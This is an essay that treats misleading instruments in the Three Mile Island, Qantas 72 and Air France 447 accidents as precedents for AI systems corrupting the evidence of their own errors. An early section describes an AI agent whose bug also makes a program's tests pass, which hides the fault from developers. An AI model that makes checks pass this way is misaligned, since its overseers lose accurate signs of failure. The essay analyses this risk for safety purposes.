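# Misleading instruments in aviation and nuclear accidents as a precedent for AI-corrupted diagnosis

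## What an indicator can and cannot tell its operator

People who run reactors, aircraft and chemical plants rely on instruments because they can seldom see what they control. A reactor operator cannot look into the core, and a pilot cannot see how fast the air moves past the wing. When an instrument gives a false reading, a competent person can make a sensible decision that worsens the situation. Three well-known accidents followed this pattern: the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sudden dives of Qantas Flight 72 off Western Australia in 2008, and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. In each, equipment with no aims of its own gave false information, or none, to the people or computers that depended on it. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also, through error alone, corrupt the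 information people need to find the error.

An *indication* is what a display, light, alarm or report shows about the state of a system. The *actual state* is the equipment's real condition, such as a valve being open. The *commanded state* is the condition that a person or control system has signaled the equipment to take, whether or not it has done so. These three usually agree, and operators get used to reading one as if it were another.

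### From the actual state to the operator's action

A home heating system shows how a reading travels. Suppose the owner of a holiday house arrives in January and sets the hall thermostat to 18 °C. The actual state of the hall is 12 °C. The thermostat contains a sensor whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A circuit converts the resistance into degrees and compares the result with the setting. Because 12 is below 18, the circuit closes a switch that signals the boiler to produce heat and also turns on an orange light. The owner sees the light, believes that the house is warming up, and goes to bed. The chain runs from the actual state through sensor, processing and display to a belief and then an action.

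Each link can fail separately. Afternoon sun on the thermostat may warm the sensor to 22 °C while the air stays at 12 °C, so the boiler never starts. A programming mistake can show the humidity in place of the temperature, so that 45 per cent appears as 45 degrees. A burnt-out bulb can make a working boiler look idle. Even when the thermostat works, the owner may take the orange light as proof of heat, but it shows only that the switch has closed, and it comes on even if the fuel tank is empty. An owner who suspects a fault may turn the dial up to 25, but that won't help if the tank is empty.

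A nuclear plant has the same chain with many more parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a study of how failing instruments affect the people who use them. The resulting report, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), traces a signal from the sensor, through units that acquire and convert it, to a logic unit. The logic unit compares the signal with set criteria and decides whether to start or move equipment. Control-room displays can take their information from any of these stages, most commonly from the signal processors and logic units, so what an operator sees has usually passed through several devices. Degraded wiring or a degraded network between the devices can deprive the operator of the same information as a failed sensor would.

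System safety, the study of accidents in complex engineered systems, has a theory of the last links, belief and action. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets it out, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to ascertain its state, and a model of how it behaves. According to Leveson, accidents often occur when the model does not match the process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The owner who goes to bed under the orange light has omitted a necessary action, though the omission was reasonable given the evidence in the hall.

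Sometimes the operator is a computer, which has only the data it receives and acts on it without any human belief in between. On the Airbus A330, the type of aircraft in both air accidents, the crew had no display of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether the wing stalls and loses lift. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) final report on Qantas 72, explains that the flight control computers used this angle directly and could command the nose down if the angle became too high.

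### When the indication stands in for the state

The orange light is a *proxy indication*, meaning that it responds to something that normally accompanies the state of interest (here, a switch closing) rather than to the state itself.

Nearly all measurement is indirect, but an indirect measurement can still follow the state it reports. An A330, for example, has no sensor that measures airspeed directly. The report on Air France 447 by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), describes how the aircraft's computers deduce speed from two pressures, the total pressure that a tube called a Pitot probe collects from the oncoming air and the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. If the aircraft slows down while the probe is clear, the total pressure falls, and so does the displayed speed. The orange light, by contrast, does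 not respond to changes in the boiler, because it takes its signal from a point upstream of the boiler. One can test any indication by asking whether it would change if the state changed and the command stayed the same.

At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed only the command sent to a relief valve, so operators believed the valve was closed when it was open and letting cooling water escape. In *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, a one-page summary in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' incident database, Marsh (2023) lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and writes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

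Designers use proxies because they are cheap and nearly always right. The orange light is right whenever the boiler works, which may be every day for ten years. That record gives the owner good reason to trust the boiler, but no reason to trust the light on the day the boiler fails, because the light has never been tested in a failure.

### Several sensors, one cause

The usual protection against a bad sensor is *redundancy*, which means having several sensors or channels for the same quantity. A computer can then compare the values and discard the odd one out. According to the BEA, the A330's flight control computers normally used the median (the middle value) of three airspeeds. If three thermometers in the hall read 12, 12 and 22 °C because the third is in the sun, the median is 12. If the sun reaches all three and they read 21, 22 and 23 °C, the median is 22, and their agreement makes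 the wrong temperature more convincing than a single thermometer would.

Using the median of three sensors protects an operator much less when the sensors can fail together. If each sensor is wrong on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the median can mislead only when at least two are wrong on the same day. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so the median is about thirty times less likely to mislead than a single sensor. If a shared cause also makes all three wrong on one day in a thousand, the probability of a misleading median rises to about 0.0013. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring it below 0.001, because the shared cause would affect them too.

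In a *common-cause failure*, several redundant channels fail from one shared cause. According to *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, these failures can be simultaneous or nearly so, and the benefit of redundancy depends on avoiding them. On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked redundant Pitot probes, and the crew and computers lost reliable airspeed readings.

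The defence against a shared cause is *diversity*, which means using channels that work on different principles, so that one cause is unlikely to disable them all. Standard definitions of redundancy and diversity overlap. In Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the entry for *redundancy* (2014) covers alternative elements whether identical or diverse, while the entry for *diversity* (2014) specifies that diversity guards against common-cause failure. The distinction still matters in practice, because an operator can infer little from the number of sensors about how many of them one event could disable.

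How different two instruments need to be depends on the cause of the error. An electronic sensor and an alcohol thermometer work on different principles, but sunlight falling on both will distort both readings. Feeling the radiator by hand would be a better check, since the sun in the hall has little effect on it. Designers therefore cannot be sure that their instruments are different enough to protect against a hazard they have not considered.

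### Wrong values that carry a valid flag

Digital systems offer a further safeguard, the *validity flag*, which is a marker sent with a data value to indicate whether the receiving system should use it. According to the ATSB, a unit on the A330 could give its output one of four status values. "Failure warning" and "no computed data" made the value invalid. "Functional test" was acceptable on the ground and invalid in flight. "Normal operation" made the value valid, but meant only that the transmitting unit had detected no problems with the data.

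A unit flags a value as valid when its self-tests detect no fault, which does not guarantee that the value is correct. The tests look for the faults that the designers foresaw, so a wrong value caused by any other kind of error goes out with the same flag as a right one. The flag is therefore also a proxy indication. The receiving system needs a true value, but the flag shows only that the unit detected no fault, which normally means that the value is true. On Qantas Flight 72, one of the aircraft's three air data units sent false angles of attack flagged as valid, and the flight control computers responded by pitching the aircraft down.

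A receiving system can also run its own checks, for instance by comparing values from several units. The A330's designers included such checks because they recognised that wrong data without an invalid flag could endanger the aircraft. But the primary method was for each unit to detect its own faults. This made faults much easier to manage, because every other system could ignore data that a unit had marked as invalid.

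### Failures that announce themselves

If the thermostat's display fails, it is much safer for it to go blank than to freeze at 18, even though a blank screen gives less information. The owner can see at once that a blank screen has no reading and will look for a thermometer, but has no reason to check a frozen one.

The NRC has turned this into a guideline for its reviewers. When a sensor, instrument or other component fails, the display should change distinctly, in a way that directly shows the information is invalid. A meter might do this by moving its needle off the scale, where no real value could put it. The guideline exists because operators have to detect that a system has failed before they can switch to a backup. It is not binding, so a design that departs from it may still be acceptable.

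A dark lamp is a poor way to signal that all is well, since a dead bulb looks the same. A false number within the normal range is worse, and a false number flagged as valid is worse still, because people are told and computers are programmed to rely on the flag. An unannounced failure gives the operator a false reading and also removes the reason to seek another.

### Errors without a goal, and errors that spoil the evidence

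An *undirected error* is one that serves no goal of the system that makes it and does not adapt to avoid detection. A blocked Pitot probe is a clear case, because it does not behave differently when a mechanic inspects it.

The corresponding question about AI is whether capable systems will fail by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by acting incoherently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which stays the same over repeated attempts at a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. It calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In all the tasks and frontier models studied, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. The effect of model size differed between experiments, though larger models were more incoherent in several settings. According to the paper, AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents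 through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

However, an error can be undirected without being incoherent. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high has no goal, but its error is entirely bias. The Three Mile Island light would also have given the same false indication every time the valve stuck open. A high share of variance is some evidence that an error is undirected, but a low share does not show that the error serves a goal.

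Many of the AI systems at issue are *AI agents*, which carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, and report what they have done. An agent is therefore both the equipment and one of the instruments. Suppose an agent introduces a bug while repairing a program. If the program's tests then fail, the developers can see that something is wrong. But if the agent's mistake also makes the tests pass whatever the program does, the repair appears successful. This is *AI-corrupted diagnosis*, in which an AI system's error also falsifies the information people use to detect or explain that error, with or without any intent to deceive.

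The accidents are relevant to AI because people need an accurate sign that a fault exists before they can correct it. Dobbe makes the same point about control in general, arguing that a controller that cannot determine a system's state cannot reliably keep it safe. Even an undirected error, which nothing is working to conceal, can be hard to correct if it also removes or falsifies the signs of trouble. At Three Mile Island and on the two flights, those signs were false or missing when people most needed them, though nobody had tampered with them. The NRC study excluded sabotage and cyberattacks and still found that deteriorating sensors sometimes mislead operators about the plant's condition.

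## A light that showed the command, not the valve: Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. A relief valve opened as designed to ease the pressure, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, while the operators thought the valve was shut because its indicator light had gone out. Two weeks after the accident, the US President appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission took more than 150 formal depositions, and the operators' testimony explains much of what they did.

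### The pressurizer and its relief valve

TMI-2 was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps pushed water through the core, where it picked up heat, and then through two steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water called the feedwater. The feedwater boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The water in the reactor loop had to stay liquid, so the plant held it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

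A large tank called the pressurizer maintained that pressure. It normally held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, and operators could raise or lower the steam pressure by heating or cooling the water. The steam also acted as a cushion when the water in the loop expanded, because steam compresses easily and liquid water hardly compresses at all. If water filled the tank, a small change in temperature could cause a large change in pressure and perhaps damage the equipment. Operators call this "going solid", and their training had taught them to prevent it.

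In normal operation the pressurizer was the only part of the loop that contained steam, so its water level rose and fell with the amount of water in the whole loop. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel itself, so the pressurizer level served as a proxy for whether the reactor had enough water. It was a good proxy as long as steam formed nowhere else in the loop.

The pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, was at the top of the pressurizer. When the pressure rose too high, the valve opened and let steam out through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building. If the PORV stuck open, operators could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a backup valve between the PORV and the pressurizer.

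To open the PORV, a control circuit sent current to a solenoid, a coil that becomes a magnet when current flows through it. The solenoid moved a lever that opened a small pilot valve. Steam pressure in a chamber behind the main disc held the disc against its seat until the open pilot valve vented the chamber. Steam on the other side then pushed the disc off its seat. To close the PORV, the circuit cut the current. The pilot valve should then have shut, letting pressure build up behind the disc again and push it back onto its seat.

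This arrangement let a small solenoid control a valve that worked against more than 2,000 psi. But electricity operated only the solenoid, and the rest depended on steam and moving parts. If something held the pilot valve open, or the main disc jammed, the PORV would stay open even with no current in the solenoid.

### Why the light went out

The PORV's light in the control room was wired to the solenoid and was lit when the solenoid had current. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that a dark light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The light would be dark whether the valve had closed properly, the disc had jammed, the pilot valve had stuck or the bulb had burned out.

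During the plant's first weeks of testing, the control room had no light for this valve. In March 1978, a year before the accident, the PORV opened because some of the plant's controls lost electrical power, and the operators had no direct way to tell that it was open. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, installed the light afterwards.

The new light was a sensible response to the event that had prompted it. In 1978 an electrical fault had opened the valve, and a light on the solenoid circuit would probably have revealed that, because the solenoid needs current to open the valve. The light was also much easier to fit than a position sensor, because the solenoid circuit already existed, whereas a sensor would have had to detect the valve's own movement in the heat of the containment building. But the light could not reveal a mechanical fault that held the valve open after the current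 had stopped.

Nobody seems to have thought the PORV important enough to need more than a light showing the command. An American Nuclear Society article argues that the plant's designers and reviewers never fully appreciated how the PORV and its block valve affected safety. Nobody told the PORV's manufacturer that the valve had to be able to close after exposure to accident conditions. The light was better than no indication, but it also gave operators a reason to stop wondering whether the valve was closed.

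### The first eight minutes

When the feedwater pumps stopped, the steam generators could no longer remove enough heat. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded into the pressurizer, compressing the steam there. Within three to six seconds the pressure reached 2,255 psi and the PORV opened. The pressure kept rising for a few more seconds, until the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive material left by fission kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as the reactor had produced before.

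Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, the point at which the PORV should have closed. The current to the solenoid stopped and the light went out, but the valve stayed open.

Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were at the controls. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, was in a glass-walled office behind them and called the foreman, Fred Scheimann, back to the control room. At first the reactor behaved much as they expected after a shutdown. The water was cooling and shrinking, so they started a pump to add more. The pressurizer level had dropped, but after 48 seconds it began to rise again.

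Two minutes into the accident, the pressure fell to 1,600 psi, according to the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident. Two high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising. Frederick testified that the rapid rise led him to believe the pumps were injecting too much water and the system would soon go solid. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

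If the PORV had been closed, his interpretation would have made sense, because pumps forcing water into a closed loop should raise the level. The light and the level seemed to confirm each other, but the open valve had made both misleading. The light was wrong because the valve had not closed when commanded. Steam escaping through the valve lowered the pressure and soon allowed water to boil in the reactor, which made the level a poor guide to how much water the system held.

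Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it falls. The NRC chronology gives 611 °F and 2,147 psi for the water leaving the core 15 seconds into the accident, which is some 35 degrees below the boiling point at that pressure. At about six minutes the pressure reached a low of 1,350 psi and the water was at 584 °F, almost exactly the boiling point that standard steam tables give for that pressure. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water out into the pressurizer.

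A rough calculation shows how far the level could mislead. The pressurizer's steam space was 700 cubic feet, or about 5,200 gallons. Suppose the loop has lost 10,000 gallons of water, and steam in the reactor and its pipes now takes up 15,200 gallons of space. If we ignore changes in the water's density, the pressurizer would be full and its level reading would be at its maximum, even though the loop held 10,000 gallons less water than at the start. At TMI-2 the reading was off the top of its scale for several minutes. The instrument correctly showed that the pressurizer was full, but this no longer meant that the reactor was full too.

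The operators responded by draining more water from the loop through the let-down system, which normally removed excess coolant. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the PORV and the let-down system, an average of 320 gallons a minute and more than a third of the loop's capacity in total. If the operators had left the two injection pumps running at their original rate, the pumps could have supplied about three times that much.

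Another problem also distracted the operators. Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and Faust had seen them running, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Lights on the panel correctly showed both valves closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody has explained why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes Faust found the valves and opened them. The President's Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

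### Other signs of an open valve

A temperature sensor in the drain pipe below the PORV measured an effect of the valve's position and did not depend on the solenoid. One emergency procedure said that 200 °F in this pipe indicated an open PORV, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130 °F. However, the PORV or a neighbouring valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe had seen readings of 198 °F and a little over 200 °F in normal operation. Under the procedures, normal readings could therefore indicate an open relief valve, and the operators had learned to ignore the limits.

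During the accident, the temperature in the pipe reached 285 °F. Zewe remembered readings of around 230 °F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's opening. This was reasonable at first, because a valve that had opened and closed again would also leave a hot pipe. The readings could distinguish an open valve from a closed one only later, when a pipe below a closed valve should have cooled. The size of the reading was not much help either, because steam cools as it expands into a pipe at low pressure. Even a wide-open valve heated this pipe to less than 300 °F, when the water in the reactor was close to 600 °F.

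The drain tank also had a pressure gauge, but it was on the back of a panel, where the operators could not see it from their normal positions. As steam poured in, the tank's pressure rose until, at about 4:15, a metal disc designed to protect the tank from overpressure burst at 190 psi and released the contents into the containment building. The tank could no longer hold pressure, so an operator who checked the gauge after that would have found a low reading. The gauge was most useful in the first 15 minutes, when the operators were busiest.

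Other signs that the reactor was losing water soon appeared. An alarm at 4:11 signalled high water in the sump, a pit that collects leaks at the bottom of the containment building. At about 4:20, detectors began counting more neutrons than normal, a sign of steam in the core. The containment building was heating up, and the operators turned on its fans and cooling equipment but did not conclude that the reactor was leaking. A worker in another building telephoned to report more than six feet of water in the sump, and Frederick got the same figure from the control-room computer. He did not know where the water had come from and feared that it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the sump pumps as a precaution, but he still did not identify the source.

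The alarms made it harder to connect these signs. About a hundred sounded within the first few minutes. Faust testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days. So a lit alarm was weak evidence that anything had changed, and the few that pointed to a leak looked like all the others.

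The computer also printed each alarm with its time, which should have helped the operators reconstruct the order of events. But the alarms came faster than the printer could handle them, and at its worst it ran 161 minutes behind, which was longer than the PORV stood open.

Soon after five o'clock, the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared that the pumps would break, so they shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. They were following their training, but the core now had no forced flow of coolant. According to the NRC chronology, the core began to heat up between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours into the accident.

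At about six, managers held a conference call. Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone checked and reported that it was. An operator had closed it 2 hours and 19 minutes into the accident, according to the commission's technical staff, though the main report gives 2 hours and 22 minutes.

It is unclear who deserves the credit for closing the valve. Frederick once testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. He also testified that the crew had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. If the second account is right, the operators stopped the leak without diagnosing it.

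Their behaviour afterwards fits that account. Pressure began to rise, but they did not restore high-pressure injection for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. The President's Commission put temperatures in parts of the core at 3,500 to 4,000 °F or more. Investigators needed several more years to discover how much of the core had melted.

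### What the dark light was worth as evidence

The light was worse than useless, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose, for illustration, that a relief valve sticks open once in every 50 openings. In 5,000 openings it will stick 100 times, but a light wired to the solenoid will go out all 5,000 times. When an operator sees the light go out, the chance that the valve is still open is 100 in 5,000, or 1 in 50, the same as before he looked.

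Now suppose that a sensor measures the position of the disc, misses 1 per cent of stuck valves, and never reports a closed valve as open. It will read "closed" for all 4,900 valves that have closed and for one of the 100 that have stuck, so the chance that a valve is open despite a "closed" reading is 1 in 4,901. Despite its faults, the sensor cuts the operator's risk of wrongly believing that a valve is closed by a factor of about a hundred, while the light does not reduce that risk at all.

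The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds after a reading equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the reading is if the valve is stuck than if it is closed:

odds after = odds before × P(reading | stuck) ÷ P(reading | closed)

The odds that the valve is stuck open start at 1 to 49. The light is certain to be dark whether the valve is stuck open or closed, so a dark light leaves the odds unchanged. A "closed" reading from the position sensor has a probability of 0.01 if the valve is stuck open and 1 if it is closed, so it reduces the odds to 1 to 4,900.

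An operator who mistakes the light for a position sensor will also misinterpret his other instruments. Suppose the drain pipe is still hot after an hour, which always happens when the valve is stuck open but only 1 time in 20 when it is closed. The hot pipe then multiplies the odds of a stuck valve by 20. For an operator who knows how the light is wired, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 20 to 49, a probability of 29 per cent. That is ample reason to close the block valve, which he can easily open again. An operator who thinks the light shows the valve's position starts at 1 to 4,900 and ends at 20 to 4,900, or about 1 chance in 246. Given his belief about the light, he will reasonably look for another explanation of the hot pipe.

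No one at TMI-2 made such calculations, and the real probabilities are unknown. But the example suggests that Zewe's explanation of the hot pipe need not have been careless. The light appeared to show that the valve had closed, the pipe had often been hot before, and the valve had certainly opened shortly before.

### The earlier stuck valves

The industry should have expected and planned for a relief valve that failed to close. The President's Commission found that PORVs had already stuck open nine times at plants supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. Nine failures in 450 openings would match the example's rate of 1 in 50, but calculating the real rate requires the actual number of openings.

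In one of these cases, at the Oconee-3 reactor in South Carolina in 1975, a relief valve stuck open and the control-room lights failed to show that it was open. Three years later, even though the industry had already seen this failure, Metropolitan Edison could still install a light at TMI-2 that would go out whether or not the valve had closed.

Another Babcock & Wilcox plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had a stuck relief valve in 1977, and its crew found the fault far sooner than the crew at TMI-2 did. The event also showed that the pressurizer level could rise while the reactor was losing water. Operators elsewhere needed to know this at least as much as they needed a better light, because the pressurizer level reading led Frederick to cut the injection.

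According to the American Nuclear Society article, the plant's formal safety analysis omitted accidents that began with a very small break in the reactor loop, and a PORV stuck open is in effect such a break. The article calls this omission and the neglect of the PORV's safety role the root causes of the accident, and argues that correcting either one would have prevented it. That may be too confident, because an analysis of small breaks would have helped only if its lessons had reached the procedures and the training. The lessons of the earlier stuck valves had not reached them.

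### Whether the operators had enough information

The technical staff of the President's Commission found that the control room had given the operators enough information to recognize what was happening. The opposing view, that the design misled them, has had much influence outside the industry, notably through the sociologist Charles Perrow, who attributed the accident to the system rather than its operators. The commissioners themselves found that equipment failures helped keep the operators from recognizing the plant's condition, but that improper decisions by poorly trained staff turned a minor incident into a major accident.

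The pressure and temperature readings best support the staff's finding. Both instruments were working, and together their readings were enough to show that the reactor's water had reached its boiling point. The President's Commission held that the falling pressure, with a constant temperature after injection began, should have clearly alerted the operators to a loss of coolant. But someone had to compare the two readings with a table of boiling points, because the plant, unlike later reactors, had no display that did so.

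How much the finding proves also depends on the time. It is hard to argue that the control room made the leak obvious when Frederick cut the injection, about four and a half minutes into the accident. The water had not yet begun to boil, the sump alarm would not sound for more than six minutes, and the drain pipe would have been hot in any case. The main evidence of a leak was the falling pressure, but the dark light and rising level pointed the other way. His training had also given him a specific reason to worry about the level.

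By 4:20, however, water was collecting in the sump, the drain tank's disc had burst, the containment building was growing hotter, and the neutron count was abnormal. A leak explained all of these signs, and none of them depended on the light or the pressurizer level. The core did not begin to heat up until well over an hour later. The staff's finding is persuasive for that period, and Davis-Besse supports it, since a crew there had worked out the same fault from similar instruments.

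Still, information can be present in a control room without being usable. The lights for the two closed feedwater valves were accurate, but the operators took eight minutes to notice them. The drain-tank gauge was also accurate, but it was behind a panel. The staff could study each reading knowing that the valve had been open, while the operators had to pick out the important readings from a hundred alarms, with a printed record that fell hours behind. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and was just as puzzled, because he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. The crew later said they had never encountered this combination at work or in simulator exercises.

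The design view also has a difficulty, because the false light alone could not have uncovered the core. If the operators had left the injection pumps running, the reactor would have had enough water even with the PORV open and everyone convinced it was shut. The President's Commission judged that the accident would then have been little more than a minor inconvenience for the company. The light explains why the leak lasted so long, but the damage also required the operators to reduce the injection, and the pressurizer level and their training influenced that decision more than the light did.

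The NRC acted on this diagnosis within days. In a bulletin, it directed plants of the same make to have operators judge the reactor's condition from the pressure and other readings as well as the pressurizer level. If low pressure had started the injection pumps automatically, operators were to keep them running until either other pumps had taken over and conditions were stable, or at least 20 minutes had passed and the water was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. These orders required no new instruments, which supports the staff's claim that the existing ones were sufficient. They also show that operators had needed a rule for combining the readings. Before the accident, their instructions had directed their attention to the level.

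## Backup sensors that failed together: Air France 447

The operators at Three Mile Island had one light for the relief valve, but the pilots of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, had three systems for measuring airspeed, computers that compared the results, and a standby instrument in case the main displays failed. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals probably blocked the probes of all three systems within a few seconds of one another. By the time the speed readings were correct again, about a minute later, the crew had put the aircraft into a climb that ended in a stall. They never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

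### From air pressure to airspeed

Air that enters the forward-facing tube of a Pitot probe comes to a stop, which raises the pressure there above the static pressure outside. The faster the aircraft flies, the greater the difference. For an airliner in cruise the standard relation is:

total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2 × M²)^3.5

Here M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At 35,000 feet the static pressure is normally about 238 hectopascals (hPa), roughly a quarter of its value at sea level. At Mach 0.8 the formula gives a total pressure of about 363 hPa, so the computer calculates the speed from a difference of 125 hPa. If ice in the tube cuts the difference to 15 hPa, the computer calculates Mach 0.3. The speed on the pilots' displays then drops from 272 to 97 knots, the figures in the BEA's example of a blocked probe.

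A false airspeed also corrupts other readings. The static pressure sensors on this version of the A330 read slightly high in cruise, and the computer corrects them by an amount that depends on the Mach number. A false Mach number therefore lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 feet. The computer also estimates the wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, which comes from motion sensors that ice does not affect. In the BEA's example, the airspeed reading falsely falls from 461 to 182 knots while the ground speed stays at 431, so the estimated wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind.

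### One cloud and three identical probes

Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so they leave no ice there for a pilot to see. Some enter the tube, where an electric heater melts them and small holes drain the water. If crystals arrive faster than the heater and drains can remove them, they block the tube, and the pressure behind the blockage falls towards the static pressure. When the aircraft leaves the densest crystals, the heater clears the tube and the reading recovers, usually within a minute or two.

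Backup sensors can fail together without any part breaking. The investigators found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the sensors' heaters, and a test of the heating during the flight would have found none either.

The A330 had one probe for the captain's display, one for the first officer's and one for standby. Each had its own heating computer and its own air data unit, the device that turns pressures into speeds. This redundancy protected the crew against a dead heater or a faulty computer, but gave little protection against too many ice crystals because the probes lacked diversity. All three had the same design and the same limits, and flew through the same cloud. The standby instrument did not help either, because it used the same probe as the third air data unit.

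The certification tests could not have fully exposed the weakness. European rules required probes to withstand supercooled water (droplets that stay liquid below freezing) at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. Airbus added its own stricter tests from 1995, some with ice crystals. But its specification assumed crystals one millimetre across, and scientists did not know the precise size and density of crystals in high clouds. Nor could any wind tunnel reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

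The aircraft also carried instruments that worked on other principles. Motion sensors measured how far the nose pointed above the horizon (the pitch), and the engine instruments showed the thrust. At a given weight and altitude, a known pitch and thrust produce a predictable speed, so a pilot can fly safely without a speed reading. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on this. It required pilots to disconnect the automatic systems, set a pitch and thrust from memory, and then look up more exact values in a table. This backup could help only if the pilots realised they needed to use the procedure.

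### What the computers did when the speeds disagreed

The first officer's airspeed reading fell first, and the captain's fell within about a second. With two of the three readings low, the median was low too, and the correct standby reading was the outlier.

The designers had provided for this with a check that did not depend on how many probes agreed. If the speed in use fell by more than 30 knots in one second, the flight control computers stopped relying on it. A real drop that fast would mean decelerating at about 1.5 g, which an airliner in cruise cannot do. The check worked, but it left the computers without a usable airspeed.

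The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 (Universal Time), and the flight controls changed from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law removes that limit and leaves the crew with only a stall warning. The automatic thrust control also disconnected when the standby probe iced up a few seconds later.

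The computers had just responded to a check designed specifically to detect several blocked probes, but the cockpit's warning screen did not name the cause. It listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the protections. It also gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger. At Three Mile Island no instrument measured the position of the valve, whereas on this aircraft the computers had detected the fault but the display did not show it to the crew.

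### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about two o'clock. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and a second co-pilot with more than twice his flying hours monitored from the captain's seat. The account below comes from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed two years later.

When the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The flying pilot said "I have the controls" and moved his stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its stops, while pulling it back. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. Meanwhile, the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

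The flying pilot may have pulled back because of a false reading. The ice had lowered the altitude on his display by some 330 feet, and the BEA suggests that he may have been trying to regain this height, which the aircraft had not lost. This might explain the first pull, but the BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. In its simulation of the flight without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little.

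Both pilots quickly noticed the speed problem. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds", and the flying pilot remarked on the poor speed display, but neither called for the procedure. The monitoring pilot read out messages from the warning screen in no clear order, then saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. As at Three Mile Island, noise made thinking harder. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the main stall warning.

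The left display became correct again at 2:10:36, after 29 seconds, and read 223 knots. The first officer's probe was clear by 2:10:46 at the latest, but the flying pilot did not benefit because his colleague, trying to give him a good reading, had switched the right display to the third air data unit, whose probe was still blocked. Switching to a backup is sensible when there is a single fault, but here the backup had the same fault and was the last of the three to recover.

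At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. The pilot flying instead applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and began to fall.

About 15 seconds into the warning, the right display and the standby instrument recovered, and all three speeds agreed at around 185 knots. The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. His colleagues told him they had lost control. In the next few seconds all the recorded speeds became invalid again.

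The stall caused this second loss of speed data, unlike the first. A Pitot probe reads correctly only when it points roughly into the oncoming air, and the air was now coming from well below the nose, so the probes gave false speeds. At 2:12:02 the flying pilot said "I have no more displays". The recording ended at 2:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea.

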